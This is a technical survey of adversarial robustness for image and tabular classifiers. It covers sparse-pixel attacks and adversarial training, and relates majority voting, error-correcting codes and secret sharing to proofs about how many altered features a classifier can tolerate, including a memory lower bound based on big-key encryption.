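*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also found some benefit from adversarial training, after which the attacks it studied generally changed more features. But those attacks limit the size of the changes, so this result is weaker evidence about an attacker who can change only a fixed number of pixels.

The linear classifier may explain why ℓ1 training does better than the other indirect methods. An ℓ∞ attacker can move the score by ε times the sum of all the |aᵢ|. Training against this attacker keeps the sum small but allows a few large coefficients, as in the classifier that failed after three changes. An ℓ1 attacker can move the score by ε times the largest |aᵢ|, so training against it limits how much any single feature can change the score. Neural networks are only roughly linear, though, and the ℓ1 networks still failed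 on five images in six.

### Training against changes to a few pixels

The most effective approach in the table trains on images with a few arbitrarily altered pixels. Both sAT and sTRADES do this with a gradient-based attack called sPGD, which adjusts the choice of pixels and their colours together. The attack takes 20 steps for each training batch and can change up to 120 pixels, six times as many as in the test. sTRADES also balances accuracy on altered images against accuracy on unaltered ones.

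The gains extend to larger images. On ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, an ordinary network had 0.0% accuracy with 200 altered pixels, while one trained with sAT kept 61.2%. On traffic signs with 600 altered pixels, the accuracies were 0.3% and 85.4%, and both networks scored above 99% on unaltered images. The traffic-sign result may be partly due to how Zhong and Liu prepared the data. They resized all the signs to 224 by 224 pixels, some from as small as 15 by 15, so many pixels in the enlarged images repeat information from their neighbours.

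This training is slow because each attack takes many steps. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried using a single step. Networks trained naively this way had 0.0% accuracy under the combined attack because they had learned to resist only the one-step attack. The same failure occurs in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training because a one-step attack changes the features by the wrong amounts. With sparse attacks, the one-step attack mainly changed the wrong pixels, so the usual remedies did little.

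Zhong and colleagues got around this by training on softer labels (for example, mostly "cat" with a little weight on the other classes), including the unaltered images in the training objective, and adding random noise. On CIFAR-10 with 20 altered pixels, their one-step method reached 63.0% accuracy after 50 minutes of training, and the best 20-step version reached 65.5% after more than five hours. Both had a clean accuracy of about 82%. Plain sTRADES had 89.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% under attack. Compared with it, both methods lost more clean accuracy than they gained in accuracy under attack, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur.

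### Attacks on tables

In tabular data, an attacker has fewer features to choose from but can often change each one a great deal. The altered record also has to make sense. For example, 100% of a web page's links can't be empty if 20% of them lead to other sites. An earlier study concluded that such constraints make classifiers harder to fool.

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, found otherwise, using an attack that looks for alterations small in both number and size. Under the same kind of constraints as in the earlier study, it succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60.0% for the earlier attacks. The constraints had seemed to protect the classifiers partly because the earlier attacks worked poorly within them. Because the new attack limits the size of changes as well as their number, the 87.6% isn't directly comparable with the results for a fixed number of pixels.

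Ignoring the constraints can also mislead. Simonetto and colleagues report that it makes classifiers look more robust than they are, even though it gives the attacker more freedom. This is probably because an attack that ignores the constraints often produces impossible records, which don't count as successes. *FraudBench* (2026) measures how conclusions about robustness on financial data change with the test procedure. A robustness figure for a table is hard to interpret without knowing which columns the attack could change and which records counted as valid.

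### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, which was misleading for several of the networks trained against few-pixel attacks. One network in Zhong and Liu's comparison kept 56.0% accuracy against PGD₀, the attack used in its training, but only 2.4% against the combined attack. The gap was even larger with naive one-step training, where one network classified 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack and 0.0% under the combined attack. The same network classified only 77.5% of unaltered images correctly, and higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a clear warning sign.

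The sTRADES network is a less extreme case. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, it kept at least 80.5% accuracy against sPGD, the attack used in its training, but only 61.4% against Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients. The gradient was misleading on this network because it describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a pixel's colour is a large one. The pixels it ranked highest therefore tended to be poor choices. GRS, which checks every suggested change against the network's actual output, lowered accuracy to 58.0%. When GRS was modified to accept every suggestion, accuracy was 87.2%.

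Even 58.0% is too high, because GRS missed some images that the older attacks broke. Counting every image broken by either GRS or the older attacks lowers the figure to 56.3%. The 65.5% reported for the best 20-step training may also be too high, since it comes from tests that didn't include GRS.

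## When does a majority vote over redundant copies stay correct?

A failed attack can't prove that a classifier is safe, but for a majority vote over redundant features a short counting argument can.

A feature or group of features is a copy of the class if a classifier can determine the class from it alone. Copies don't have to look alike. One instrument might report the valve's position as 0 or 1, and another might report the flow through the pipe in litres per second.

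Suppose each of n features is a copy, meaning that every feature i has a rule gᵢ such that gᵢ(xᵢ) = y for every unaltered input x of class y. The classifier applies all n rules and outputs the class that more than half of them vote for. The majority theorem, which Döttling and colleagues prove for their encrypted task, states that if |T| > n/2, this output is correct for every x′ with Δ_T(x, x′) < 1.

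To prove this, take any feature i in T. The attacker can't have changed it, so x′ᵢ = xᵢ and gᵢ(x′ᵢ) = y. The correct class therefore gets at least |T| votes, which is more than half. The other f = n − |T| features may produce any votes, but there are fewer than n/2 of them, so they can't change the majority.

The classifier never uses T, so the same vote is safe for every protected set with more than n/2 features, whether the attacker picks T before training, after studying the classifier or again for each input. The proof also puts no limit on the attacker's computing power or knowledge. But it requires every rule gᵢ to be right on every unaltered input, so voters that sometimes err without an attack need a different analysis.

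Since |T| = n − f, the condition |T| > n/2 is the same as n ≥ 2f + 1. Five valve sensors tolerate two false readings, and 101 sensors would tolerate 50.

### One bit under three keys

Döttling and colleagues introduce their task with a small example in which the class is a single bit b. An input consists of three encryptions of b, each under its own secret key:

(Enc(K₁, b), Enc(K₂, b), Enc(K₃, b))

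A classifier with key Kᵢ can decrypt feature i and read b, so for that classifier the feature is a copy of b. Without the keys, a classifier can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. The attacker may replace one of the three features.

Let b = 1, and suppose the attacker replaces the second feature with an encryption of 0. A classifier with all three keys decrypts 1, 0 and 1, so the majority is still 1. The attacker could instead send a meaningless string as the second feature, but that would also affect only one vote.

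A classifier that has only K₂ gives the wrong answer, because it can extract no information from the first and third features, and the second looks exactly like part of a genuine input of class 0. If the learner had been told that the first feature was protected, it could have given the classifier K₁ alone, and the answer would have been right. Storing all the keys makes this information unnecessary but makes the model larger.

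The vote over the valve sensors works in the same way but needs no keys, because the rule gᵢ just returns the reading.

### Reading one copy, f + 1 copies or 2f + 1 copies

A plant may have more sensors than it needs to read. How many it needs depends on what the engineers know and on whether the classifier is allowed to abstain.

If they know one protected sensor, they need only that one.

If the engineers know only that at most f sensors are false, f + 1 copies are enough to detect tampering. At least one reading is genuine, so if all of them agree, the answer is right. If they disagree, someone has altered at least one, and the classifier can raise an alarm. With only f copies, the attacker can change them all to the same wrong class, and the result looks like an ordinary input.

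Detection doesn't show whether the valve is open, and an attacker who only wants to cause disruption can set off the alarm at will. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes a similar problem with two relay computers built by Bell Telephone Laboratories. About two or three of their 8,900 relays failed each day. The machines checked themselves, so failures didn't cause undetected errors, but computations often halted on nights and weekends, when nobody was there to make repairs. This led Hamming to look for ways to correct errors as well as detect them.

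Correction takes 2f + 1 copies. By the majority theorem that many are enough, because at least f + 1 of them are genuine. To see that 2f are too few, let f = 2 and suppose the classifier reads four sensors and receives

(0, 0, 1, 1).

The attacker has changed the last two readings if the valve is closed and the first two if it is open. The classifier sees the same four readings in both situations, so any fixed answer is wrong in one of them. A classifier that answers at random still errs at least half the time in one of the two situations. The same argument works for any f, because the attacker can make f copies show one class while the other f show another.

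The classifier can stop reading the 2f + 1 copies as soon as f + 1 of them agree, because at least one of those is genuine. When there is no attack, the first f + 1 readings agree, so correction requires no more readings than detection.

Blank readings do less harm than false ones because the classifier can detect and ignore them. If e of the n readings are blank and up to f others are false, the majority of the remaining n − e readings is correct whenever n ≥ e + 2f + 1. Five sensors can therefore cope with four blanks, with two blanks and one false reading, or with two false readings.

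### When may the classifier refuse to answer?

With five sensors, the engineers can choose how much agreement to require before the classifier answers. Under a stricter rule, the classifier avoids wrong answers under larger attacks but refuses to answer more often.

| Rule for five sensors | Gives the right answer with up to | Gives no wrong answer with up to |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 2 false readings | 2 false readings |
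| Answer only if at least four agree | 1 false reading | 3 false readings |
| Answer only if all five agree | 0 false readings | 4 false readings |

Hamming lists the same three options for any code whose valid strings differ from one another in at least five positions.

Döttling and colleagues draw a related distinction between strong and weak robustness. A strongly robust classifier must keep answering correctly under attack. A weakly robust one may refuse to answer, but it must not accept an altered input of one class as a genuine input of the other. The middle rule in the table is strongly robust against one false reading and weakly robust against three. The best rule depends on the consequences of a refusal. If a plant has an operator on duty, someone can check the valve, while a self-driving car may have to act on the readings it has.

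### Several classes and tied votes

The majority theorem also holds for more than two classes. If every unaltered copy reveals the class, the correct class gets at least n − f votes and no other class gets more than f.

The calculation changes when some votes go to other classes even without an attack. Suppose nine voters give five votes to class A and two each to B and C, so A leads each by three. If the attacker changes one vote from A to B, A still leads B by four votes to three. A second such change puts B ahead by four to three, and B wins. Each change from A to B cuts A's lead over B by two, because A loses a vote and B gains one, while a change from C to B would cut it by only one.

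The number of altered votes a winner can survive depends on how the other votes are split as well as on the winner's own total. A winner with five of nine votes survives one altered vote if the other four are split evenly between two rivals, but none if all four go to the same rival.

Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate that a prediction can withstand altered votes numbering up to half the vote gap, rounded down. This is correct for an odd gap, however the classifier breaks ties. With a gap of 4, two altered votes can produce a tie, and the prediction stays the same only if the tie goes to the original winner. Mesterharm and colleagues break ties at random, so they require the gap to be more than twice the number of altered votes. Under their rule, a prediction with a gap of 4 can withstand one altered vote.

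The tie rule also matters with perfect copies if n is even. In Döttling and colleagues' classifier, class 1 needs more than half of the votes, so a tie goes to class 0. Suppose four sensors report whether a valve is open (1) or closed (0), and an attacker controls two of them. The vote is always correct when the valve is closed, but the attacker can make an open valve look closed by forcing a tie. Engineers can choose the tie rule that prevents the more dangerous mistake, but to prevent both they need a fifth sensor that the attacker doesn't control.

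### A limit on every classifier

Whether a different classifier can tolerate more changes than a majority vote depends on how many features separate the classes.

Let x and z be unaltered inputs from different classes that differ in r features, with r ≤ 2f. Split those r features into two groups, A and B, with at most f features in each. Let v be the input that matches z on A and x everywhere else. Since v differs from x only on A and from z only on B, an attacker who can alter up to f features can reach it from either input. Any classifier assigns v a single class, which is wrong for x or for z. Both inputs can therefore be safe only if r > 2f.

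For the valve, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) differ in five features, so no classifier can tolerate three false readings in both situations. The majority vote tolerates two, which is the best possible result.

The limit also applies to images. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. If both count as genuine digits, no classifier can be correct on both after any 10 pixels are altered, because some image differs from each in exactly 10 pixels. A classifier can still tolerate more changes to one image if it tolerates fewer to the other. If it is correct on x after any a changes and on z after any b changes, then a + b must be less than r, the number of features in which x and z differ. Here r is 20, so a classifier that tolerates any 12 altered pixels in the 3 can tolerate at most 7 in the 5.

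Conversely, if all pairs of unaltered inputs from different classes differ in more than 2f features, a classifier that returns the class of the unaltered input closest to the one it receives is safe on all of them. The received input differs from the original in at most f features and from any unaltered input of another class in more than f, so the closest one has the right class.

Enough distance between the classes guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but it may be impossible to find or run in practice. Döttling and colleagues describe earlier work that starts from a task assumed to be impossible to learn efficiently. The construction encodes each input with an error-correcting code and adds one feature that gives the class directly. An ordinary classifier reads only the added feature, so an attacker can fool it by changing that feature. The other features still determine the class,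 so a classifier with enough computing time can be robust. But an efficient robust classifier would also solve the original task, which contradicts the assumption.

### When the attacker can reach only certain combinations

The condition |T| > n/2 allows for an attacker who can choose any f features to alter. If the engineers know which combinations of features can be altered together, they can sometimes tolerate more altered features.

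Suppose the attacker can do exactly one of three things: open a cabinet that contains sensors 1, 2 and 3, break into a link used by sensors 1 and 4, or break into a link used by sensors 2 and 5. The protected sets are then {4, 5}, {2, 3, 5} and {1, 3, 4}, respectively. No sensor is in all three, so the engineers can't rely on any single one. An ordinary majority vote fails if the attacker opens the cabinet, because three of the five readings are then false.

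Giving the sensors unequal numbers of votes solves the problem. Sensors 1 and 2 get one vote each, sensor 3 gets two, and sensors 4 and 5 get three each, for a total of ten. In each of the three cases, the attacker controls four votes and the other six are genuine.

In general, a safe classifier for perfect copies exists exactly when every two possible protected sets share a feature. The classifier can find a possible protected set whose copies all show the same class, and output that class. This answer is correct because the real protected set is one such set, and any other shares a feature with it that shows the correct class. If two possible protected sets had no feature in common, the attacker could produce an input where one showed "open" and the other "closed", and no classifier could determine which set was protected. The majority theorem is a special case, because two sets that each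 contain more than half of the features must overlap.

### Voting as error correction

Engineers faced the same mathematical problem when they sent messages over unreliable lines. An error-correcting code is a list of valid strings, each standing for a message, and the receiver has to recover the message after some positions have changed. Using the distance now named after him, Hamming showed that a minimum distance of 2 between valid strings lets the receiver detect one error, a distance of 3 lets it correct one, and a distance of 5 lets it correct two. No smaller distance is enough in any of these cases. Correcting f errors requires a distance of at least 2f + 1, which is the same condition as r > 2f.

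The five valve sensors form a repetition code, with 00000 and 11111 as its valid strings, and a majority vote decodes it. In classification, though, one class usually contains many inputs, which can lie close together without harm because only the distance between classes matters.

Repetition uses a lot of features. Encoding 16 classes as four bits and repeating each bit three times takes 12 features and corrects any single error. Hamming's code also corrects any single error, but takes only seven features. Four positions hold the bits, and the other three are set so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s: {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 3, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}.

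In Hamming's example, the string for class 12 is 0111100, and an error in the fifth position turns it into 0111000. The first and third groups now contain an odd number of 1s, while the second still contains an even number. Position 5 is the only one in the first and third groups but not in the second, so the receiver knows to change it back.

A vote between classifiers with separate features couldn't correct this error, because each classifier would need at least four binary features to tell 16 classes apart, and two would need eight. The seven features contain enough redundancy to correct an error, even though they don't contain two separate copies of the class.

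### A class hidden in seven shares

The contrast is sharper if no small group of features reveals anything about the class. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a secret number into n shares so that any k of them reveal it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. The secret is the constant term of a polynomial of degree at most k − 1 whose other coefficients are random, and the shares are the polynomial's values at 1, 2, …, n. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime larger than both n and the secret.

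For seven shares with k = 3, let the prime be 11, let the class be 0 or 1, and take

q(u) = 1 + 3u + 2u².

The class is q(0) = 1. At u = 1 the value is 6, at u = 2 it is 15, which leaves a remainder of 4, and so on. The classifier receives the seven features

(6, 4, 6, 1, 0, 3, 10).

Any three shares determine a polynomial of degree at most 2, and therefore the class. Two shares fit one such polynomial with q(0) = 0 and another with q(0) = 1, and the random coefficients make both equally likely. A learning algorithm that examined the features only one at a time or in pairs would find no relation to the class and might discard all seven.

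Now let the attacker change the second share from 4 to 8 and the fifth from 0 to 6:

(6, 8, 6, 1, 6, 3, 10).

To recover the class, the classifier searches for a polynomial of degree at most 2 that fits at least five of the seven shares. The original polynomial, q, fits the five unaltered shares. No other polynomial of degree at most 2 fits five shares, because any two sets of five shares out of seven have at least three in common, and three shares determine the polynomial. The classifier therefore finds q and outputs 1. With only seven shares, it can do this by trying all 35 groups of three.

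The strings of values of such polynomials form a Reed–Solomon code, and faster decoding methods exist for larger cases. *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* points out that Shamir's method is closely related to these codes and that their decoding algorithms extend it.

Voting over separate groups does much worse on the same input. Seven shares provide only two separate groups of three, such as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The voter for the first group calculates the class as 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). On the unaltered shares this is 18 − 12 + 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. With the altered second share it is 18 − 24 + 6 = 0. The altered fifth share has the same effect on the other voter, so the vote is unanimous and wrong. Even one altered share can produce a tie, so the vote isn't guaranteed to correct any change.

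Two altered shares are the most any classifier can correct here. Different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree on at most two shares, so inputs of different classes differ in at least five shares, and some pairs differ in exactly five. Three changes would therefore violate the condition r > 2f.

For n features of which any k reveal the class in this way, decoding corrects (n − k)/2 altered features, rounded down. Separate voters with k features each can correct just under half as many as there are voters. With 99 features the difference grows quickly:

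| Features needed to read the class (k) | Altered features corrected by decoding | Separate voters | Altered features corrected by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 99 | 49 |
| 3 | 48 | 33 | 16 |
| 10 | 44 | 9 | 4 |
| 30 | 34 | 3 | 1 |

The two methods are equally good when k = 1, because the polynomial is then a constant and every share is a copy of the class.

One can also describe the decoder as a vote among all 35 groups of three shares, provided each group votes for a whole polynomial instead of a class. With two altered shares, 10 groups are untouched and vote for the correct polynomial. A wrong polynomial can fit at most four shares, the two altered ones and two others, so it gets at most four votes. The correct polynomial therefore wins by at least six votes. It wins even though the attacker has changed the inputs of 25 of the 35 groups, because those 25 can't all produce the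 same wrong polynomial.

The number of shares needed also depends on what the attacker can see. In secret sharing, people who might alter shares must not learn the secret, so k, the number of shares needed to recover it, must be larger than f, the number altered. With k = f + 1, correction needs n ≥ 3f + 1 shares in total, so seven shares are just enough when f = 2. Cheraghchi (2018), in *Nearly optimal robust secret sharing*, proves that adding an authentication tag to the secret raises the fraction of altered shares that can be tolerated from below a third to below a half. Several secrets may then fit the altered shares, but with high probability only the right one matches its tag.

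Cheraghchi's result assumes that all the shares arrive at once, so the attacker has to choose the false ones without seeing the rest. An intruder who sees only the two sensors they control is in a similar position. But someone who alters an image usually sees all of it, so they could work out a false secret with a matching tag.

A Reed–Solomon decoder needs a known formula that links the features, which few datasets have. A majority vote needs only groups of features that are each enough to determine the class. A learning algorithm can train a classifier on each group without information about how the groups are related.

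## What does it cost not to know in advance which features are safe?

A majority vote works even when T is unknown, but the classifier must store a rule for reading every copy it uses. For the valve, these rules take almost no memory. Döttling and colleagues designed a task in which every rule takes a lot of memory. On this task, a classifier with a small memory can resist the attacker if the learning algorithm is given T, but not if the attacker chooses T after training.

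### One key or thousands

Each of the n features is an encryption of the class, 0 or 1, under its own pair of keys, with a short public key for encryption and a long secret key for decryption. Each secret key is a string of ℓ random bits, so it can't be compressed. The learning algorithm passes the classifier a model, which is all the information the classifier may keep from training. The model size is its length in bits.

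If the learning algorithm is given T, it needs to store only one protected feature's secret key, so the model size is about ℓ bits. Without T, it can store all n keys for a majority vote, which requires nℓ bits.

Döttling and colleagues give an example with n = 10⁴, ℓ = 10¹⁰ and an attacker who controls a quarter of the features. They state that no model smaller than 2.5·10¹² bits is robust. But 2,500 keys of 10¹⁰ bits come to 2.5·10¹³ bits, so the printed figure is ten times too small. Not knowing T therefore multiplies the required storage by about 2,500, rather than the 250 implied by the printed figure.

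The earlier counts of copies give the number of whole keys that a classifier needs when f = 2,500:

| Situation | Keys stored | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| Learner knows T | 1 | 10¹⁰ bits (1.25 gigabytes) |
| Learner doesn't know T, classifier may refuse to answer | 2,501 | 2.5·10¹³ bits (3.1 terabytes) |
| Learner doesn't know T, classifier must answer | 5,001 | 5·10¹³ bits (6.3 terabytes) |
| Learner stores every key | 10,000 | 10¹⁴ bits (12.5 terabytes) |

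With f + 1 keys, the classifier can also answer correctly if it is told T along with the input, because every possible T contains at least one of those f + 1 features. With only f keys, the attacker can alter every feature the classifier can read, so knowing T no longer helps.

The table assumes that the learner stores whole keys, but a learner might instead store half of each key, or a short summary of all of them. The main work in the paper is to show that any such method still needs enough memory to hold at least about f + 1 whole keys.

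### Keys that no one can shorten

Suppose an encryption scheme had keys of 10¹⁰ bits but used only the first 256. The learner could then keep only those bits of every key. Standard definitions of security don't rule this out, because they assume an opponent who has never seen the secret key. Here the learner sees all the secret keys and decides what to keep.

Big-key encryption addresses this problem. Cryptographers developed it to stop intruders from stealing keys from a computer, on the principle that a partial copy of a huge key should be useless. Döttling and colleagues need a version with short public keys and short encrypted messages, because the attacker in their proof has to produce inputs of either class without holding 10¹⁴ bits of secrets.

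They define the security they need, which they call key-knowledge security, with a two-player game. The first player sees both keys and writes a hint of any length. The second player gets the hint, the public key and an encrypted random bit, and must guess the bit. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The scheme is secure if any hint that lets the second player do noticeably better than that also lets an efficient program, called an extractor, recover the entire secret key from what that player knows.

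The scheme uses a random string of ℓ bits as the core of the secret key and publishes a short fingerprint of it, computed with a hash function. A tool called laconic conditional disclosure of secrets then encrypts messages so that only someone who knows a string with that fingerprint can read them. The encrypted messages stay short however long the string is. Decrypting with a different string would mean finding two strings with the same fingerprint, which the hash function is chosen to make infeasible, so anyone who can decrypt must know the original string. The scheme relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of the learning-with-errors problem.

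### Strong and weak robustness

Döttling and colleagues define strong robustness using a classifier's advantage, which is its accuracy minus 1/2, so it is 0 for blind guessing and 1/2 for a perfect classifier. A classifier is strongly robust if its advantage stays above some ε > 0 against every efficient attacker who respects the limit, except with a small probability that training went badly. An attacker can therefore succeed by causing refusals, without producing a particular wrong answer, because refusals also lower accuracy.

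A weakly robust classifier must answer "open" more often, by some margin γ, for genuine inputs from an open valve than for altered inputs from a closed one, and likewise for "closed". Suppose it answers "open" for 99% of the genuine inputs and 10% of the altered ones, and refuses the rest. The difference is 89 percentage points, so the attacker has mostly failed under this definition. An informal overview in the appendix counts refusals that the attacker can reliably trigger as a success for the attacker, but the formal definition doesn't.

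Both the classifier with one protected key and the majority vote are strongly robust. The impossibility result rules out even weak robustness for small models, so adding an alarm to a small classifier doesn't make it robust.

### How the attacker finds the right features

The attacker can send inputs to the classifier and see its outputs. It can also use the n public keys to make inputs that contain any mixture of encrypted 0s and 1s. The attacker uses these queries to find out which features affect the output.

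The attacker starts with inputs of class b and replaces the first feature with an encryption of the opposite class. If the classifier answers b about as often as before, the attacker leaves the first feature flipped in all later tests. If the rate changes, the attacker restores the feature and marks it as sensitive. The attacker then tests the remaining features one at a time in the same way, until all n features have been tested.

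At the end, the attacker knows how to construct inputs that the classifier assigns to class b. In these inputs, the sensitive features encrypt b and all the others encrypt the opposite class. To carry out the attack, the attacker takes a genuine input of the opposite class and changes only the sensitive features to encryptions of b. The altered input has exactly this form, so the classifier outputs b.

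Keeping the earlier flips in place is essential. Suppose there are five features, and the classifier holds keys 1, 2 and 3 and takes a majority vote. Flipping any one feature alone never changes the answer, so separate tests would find nothing. In the cumulative test, feature 1 stays flipped, and flipping either feature 2 or feature 3 then changes the majority, so features 2 and 3 are the sensitive ones. The attacker alters those two, which gives the classifier two false votes and one genuine one. The protected set is T = {1, 4, 5}, so the attacker has stayed within a limit of f = 2.

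If the classifier holds all five keys, the same procedure marks features 3, 4 and 5 as sensitive. The attacker would have to alter three features, which exceeds its limit. This agrees with the majority theorem.

The remaining step is to show that a small model can't have many sensitive features. If feature i is sensitive, the classifier's answers depend on whether that feature encrypts 0 or 1. Anyone with the model could therefore put an unknown encrypted bit in position i, fill the other positions as in the attacker's test, and use the classifier's answers to guess the bit. By key-knowledge security, the extractor can then recover all of secret key i.

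With f + 1 sensitive features, the extractor would recover f + 1 keys, containing (f + 1)ℓ random bits in total. Suppose the model has λ fewer bits than that, where λ is the security parameter (about 1,000 in the example). There are then 2^λ times fewer possible models than key combinations, so almost no combination is recoverable. For example, a 30-bit model can distinguish at most 2³⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of two 20-bit keys, fewer than one in a thousand. A strict count would also include the public keys, since the extractor can use them, but they are short compared with ℓ.

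A model of up to (f + 1)ℓ − λ bits therefore has at most f sensitive features. The attacker chooses T from the remaining features, so it doesn't need to alter the protected ones.

### The exact theorem

The theorem at the end of the appendix covers models of at most nℓ/2 bits that classify unaltered inputs better than chance. (The theorem requires an "advantage" of at least 1/2 + ε, but by the paper's definition an advantage can't exceed 1/2, so this must refer to accuracy.) For every γ > 0, an attacker running in time polynomial in λ and 1/γ can make altered inputs pass for the other class almost as often as genuine ones do, with a difference of less than γ. In the example with 10⁴ features, the limit nℓ/2 is 5·10¹³ bits.

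The attack printed in the appendix mistakenly changes the features that the classifier is insensitive to, which would leave the classifier's answer unchanged. The outline in the main text correctly changes the features it is sensitive to.

A polynomial number of queries can still be enormous. The attacker can only estimate how often the classifier gives each answer. If each estimate is accurate to within δ, the proof allows each flip the attacker keeps to shift the true rate by up to 5δ, and these shifts can add up over n features. To keep the total shift to at most 0.1 when n = 10⁴, δ can be at most 2·10⁻⁶. At the appendix's rate of λ/δ² samples per estimate, this takes more than 10¹⁸ queries. The number is this high because the proof covers every conceivable classifier. If a classifier stores whole keys and takes a vote, each flip changes its answer either always or never, so a few queries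 per feature are enough.

### How a learner gets the keys from examples

So far the learner has received the keys directly. This makes its task easier, which strengthens the impossibility result, but an ordinary learner sees only labelled examples and can learn nothing from encrypted features without the keys. Döttling and colleagues therefore attach a small piece of information about the keys to each example.

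They write all the keys as one long list of numbers s₁, s₂, …, s_t, each λ bits long. Each example comes with a random number z and the value

p(z) = s₁ + s₂z + s₃z² + … + s_t z^(t−1),

calculated in a finite number system, as in Shamir's secret sharing. Here every coefficient is part of the secret. After t examples with different values of z, the learner can solve for the whole list. The classifier ignores the two extra numbers, so the attacker gains nothing by changing them.

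In the example, the two numbers add 2,000 bits to an input of ten million bits. The learner needs about 10¹¹ examples, because the keys contain 10¹⁴ bits and each example reveals 1,000 of them. With this method, a learner has to collect all the keys even if it needs only one.

Döttling and colleagues conclude that, for some tasks, a learner that doesn't know the metric can be robust only by storing essentially the entire training data in the model. This is true if the training data are the keys themselves, but a learner that extracts the keys from its examples can store far less. 10¹¹ examples of 10⁷ bits each take up 10¹⁸ bits, which is 10,000 times as much as all the keys.

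### Where the storage penalty disappears

The penalty arises because knowing how to read one feature doesn't help in reading another. Real features seldom differ that much. For example, five identical flow meters can share one rule, so the model hardly grows when the plant adds a sixth. Levine and Feizi's image classifier likewise applies one network to many random selections of pixels instead of storing a separate network for each. The theorem shows that the penalty for not knowing T can be very large, but it doesn't establish the penalty's size for ordinary images or tables.

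The bound also assumes that the classifier has limited computing power. The public keys are short, and in principle they determine how each encrypted bit decrypts. A classifier with unlimited time could store only the public keys, break the encryption and take the majority.

The attacker's ability to test the classifier matters just as much. Suppose the attacker can alter 2,500 of the 10,000 features but can't send queries or inspect the model. The learner can pick 101 features at random, store their keys and classify by majority vote. This takes about 1% of the memory needed for all the keys. An attacker who doesn't know which features were picked will alter about 25 of the 101 on average. The chance of altering 51 or more, enough to win the vote, is below one in a million. The defence fails once the attacker can find out which features the classifier uses. An attacker who steals the model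 can test it privately, so limiting queries to the live system isn't enough.

### Hardness when everyone knows the metric

Some robust classification tasks are hard even if the defender knows the attacker's limit exactly. Döttling and colleagues trace this line of work to Bubeck and colleagues and to Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan. The construction described earlier produces one such task by using an error-correcting code to protect a problem that is hard to learn and adding a feature that reveals the class. Another result by Bubeck and colleagues concerns the statistical query model, where a learner receives only averages over the data, not individual examples.

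In the coded task, a larger model can't make an efficient classifier robust; that would take a computational breakthrough. In the big-key task, efficient robust classifiers exist whether or not the learner knows T, but they need more storage when it doesn't. An engineer facing the big-key task can therefore either find out T or add storage.

Computational hardness can also help the defender. Döttling and colleagues mention work by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that uses digital signatures to make attacks under an ℓ0 limit harder.

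### Two attackers that no single classifier can resist

If the metric that limits the alterations is not known in advance, even a classifier with unlimited storage may do no better than a trivial one. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) call two types of alteration mutually exclusive if no classifier does better than a trivial one when its error is averaged over both. They prove that two types of alteration are mutually exclusive in a simple artificial task.

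The class is −1 or +1. One strong feature equals the class with some fixed probability of at least 1/2. Each of many weak features has a mean of +η or −η, depending on the class, and normally distributed noise with variance 1. For instance, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, the sign of their sum gives the right class 97.7% of the time. One attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.04 in this example. The other can make changes whose total size is at most 2.

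The two are incompatible because the attackers can make inputs from opposite classes look the same. The first attacker can take an input of class +1 and lower every weak feature by 0.04, so that the weak features look like class −1 while the strong feature still looks like class +1. The second attacker can take an input of class −1 and reverse the sign of the strong feature, a change of 2, which gives exactly the same distribution. Any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to at least 100%. The same holds with the classes swapped. Averaged over the two attackers, the error is therefore at least 50%, no better than always answering +1.

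Because the second attacker alters just one feature, the argument also applies to a defender who doesn't know whether to expect one arbitrary change or a small change everywhere. This is the same conflict as between two protected sets that share no features, which can't arise in the big-key task.

Tramèr and Boneh also found trade-offs on real images, though much milder ones. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks against a small change to every value (ℓ∞), against a limited sum of changes (ℓ1), or against whichever of the two was worse for each training image:

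| Attack used in training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under ℓ1 attack | Accuracy under the worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Worse of the two | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without a trade-off, a single network could reach 66.2% in the last column. Preparing for both attacks therefore lowered the score by about five percentage points, much less than preparing for the wrong one did.

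The results were worse on MNIST. Networks trained against a single ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack kept between 71.8% and 91.1% accuracy under that attack, but the best network trained against all three kept only 52.4% when the attacker could choose the most damaging of the three. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of this drop to the training method. The networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which stops ℓ∞ attacks but also masks the gradients that the other training attacks rely on. The networks therefore seemed to resist those other attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients broke them. Better training could recover this part of the lost accuracy.

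*On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) also reports that protection against ℓ∞ changes doesn't carry over to ℓ2 changes, even though the ℓ∞ examples seen in training all lie within a suitable ℓ2 limit. This is less surprising given that, for a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 limit wide enough to include every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 also lets the attacker turn a black pixel white.

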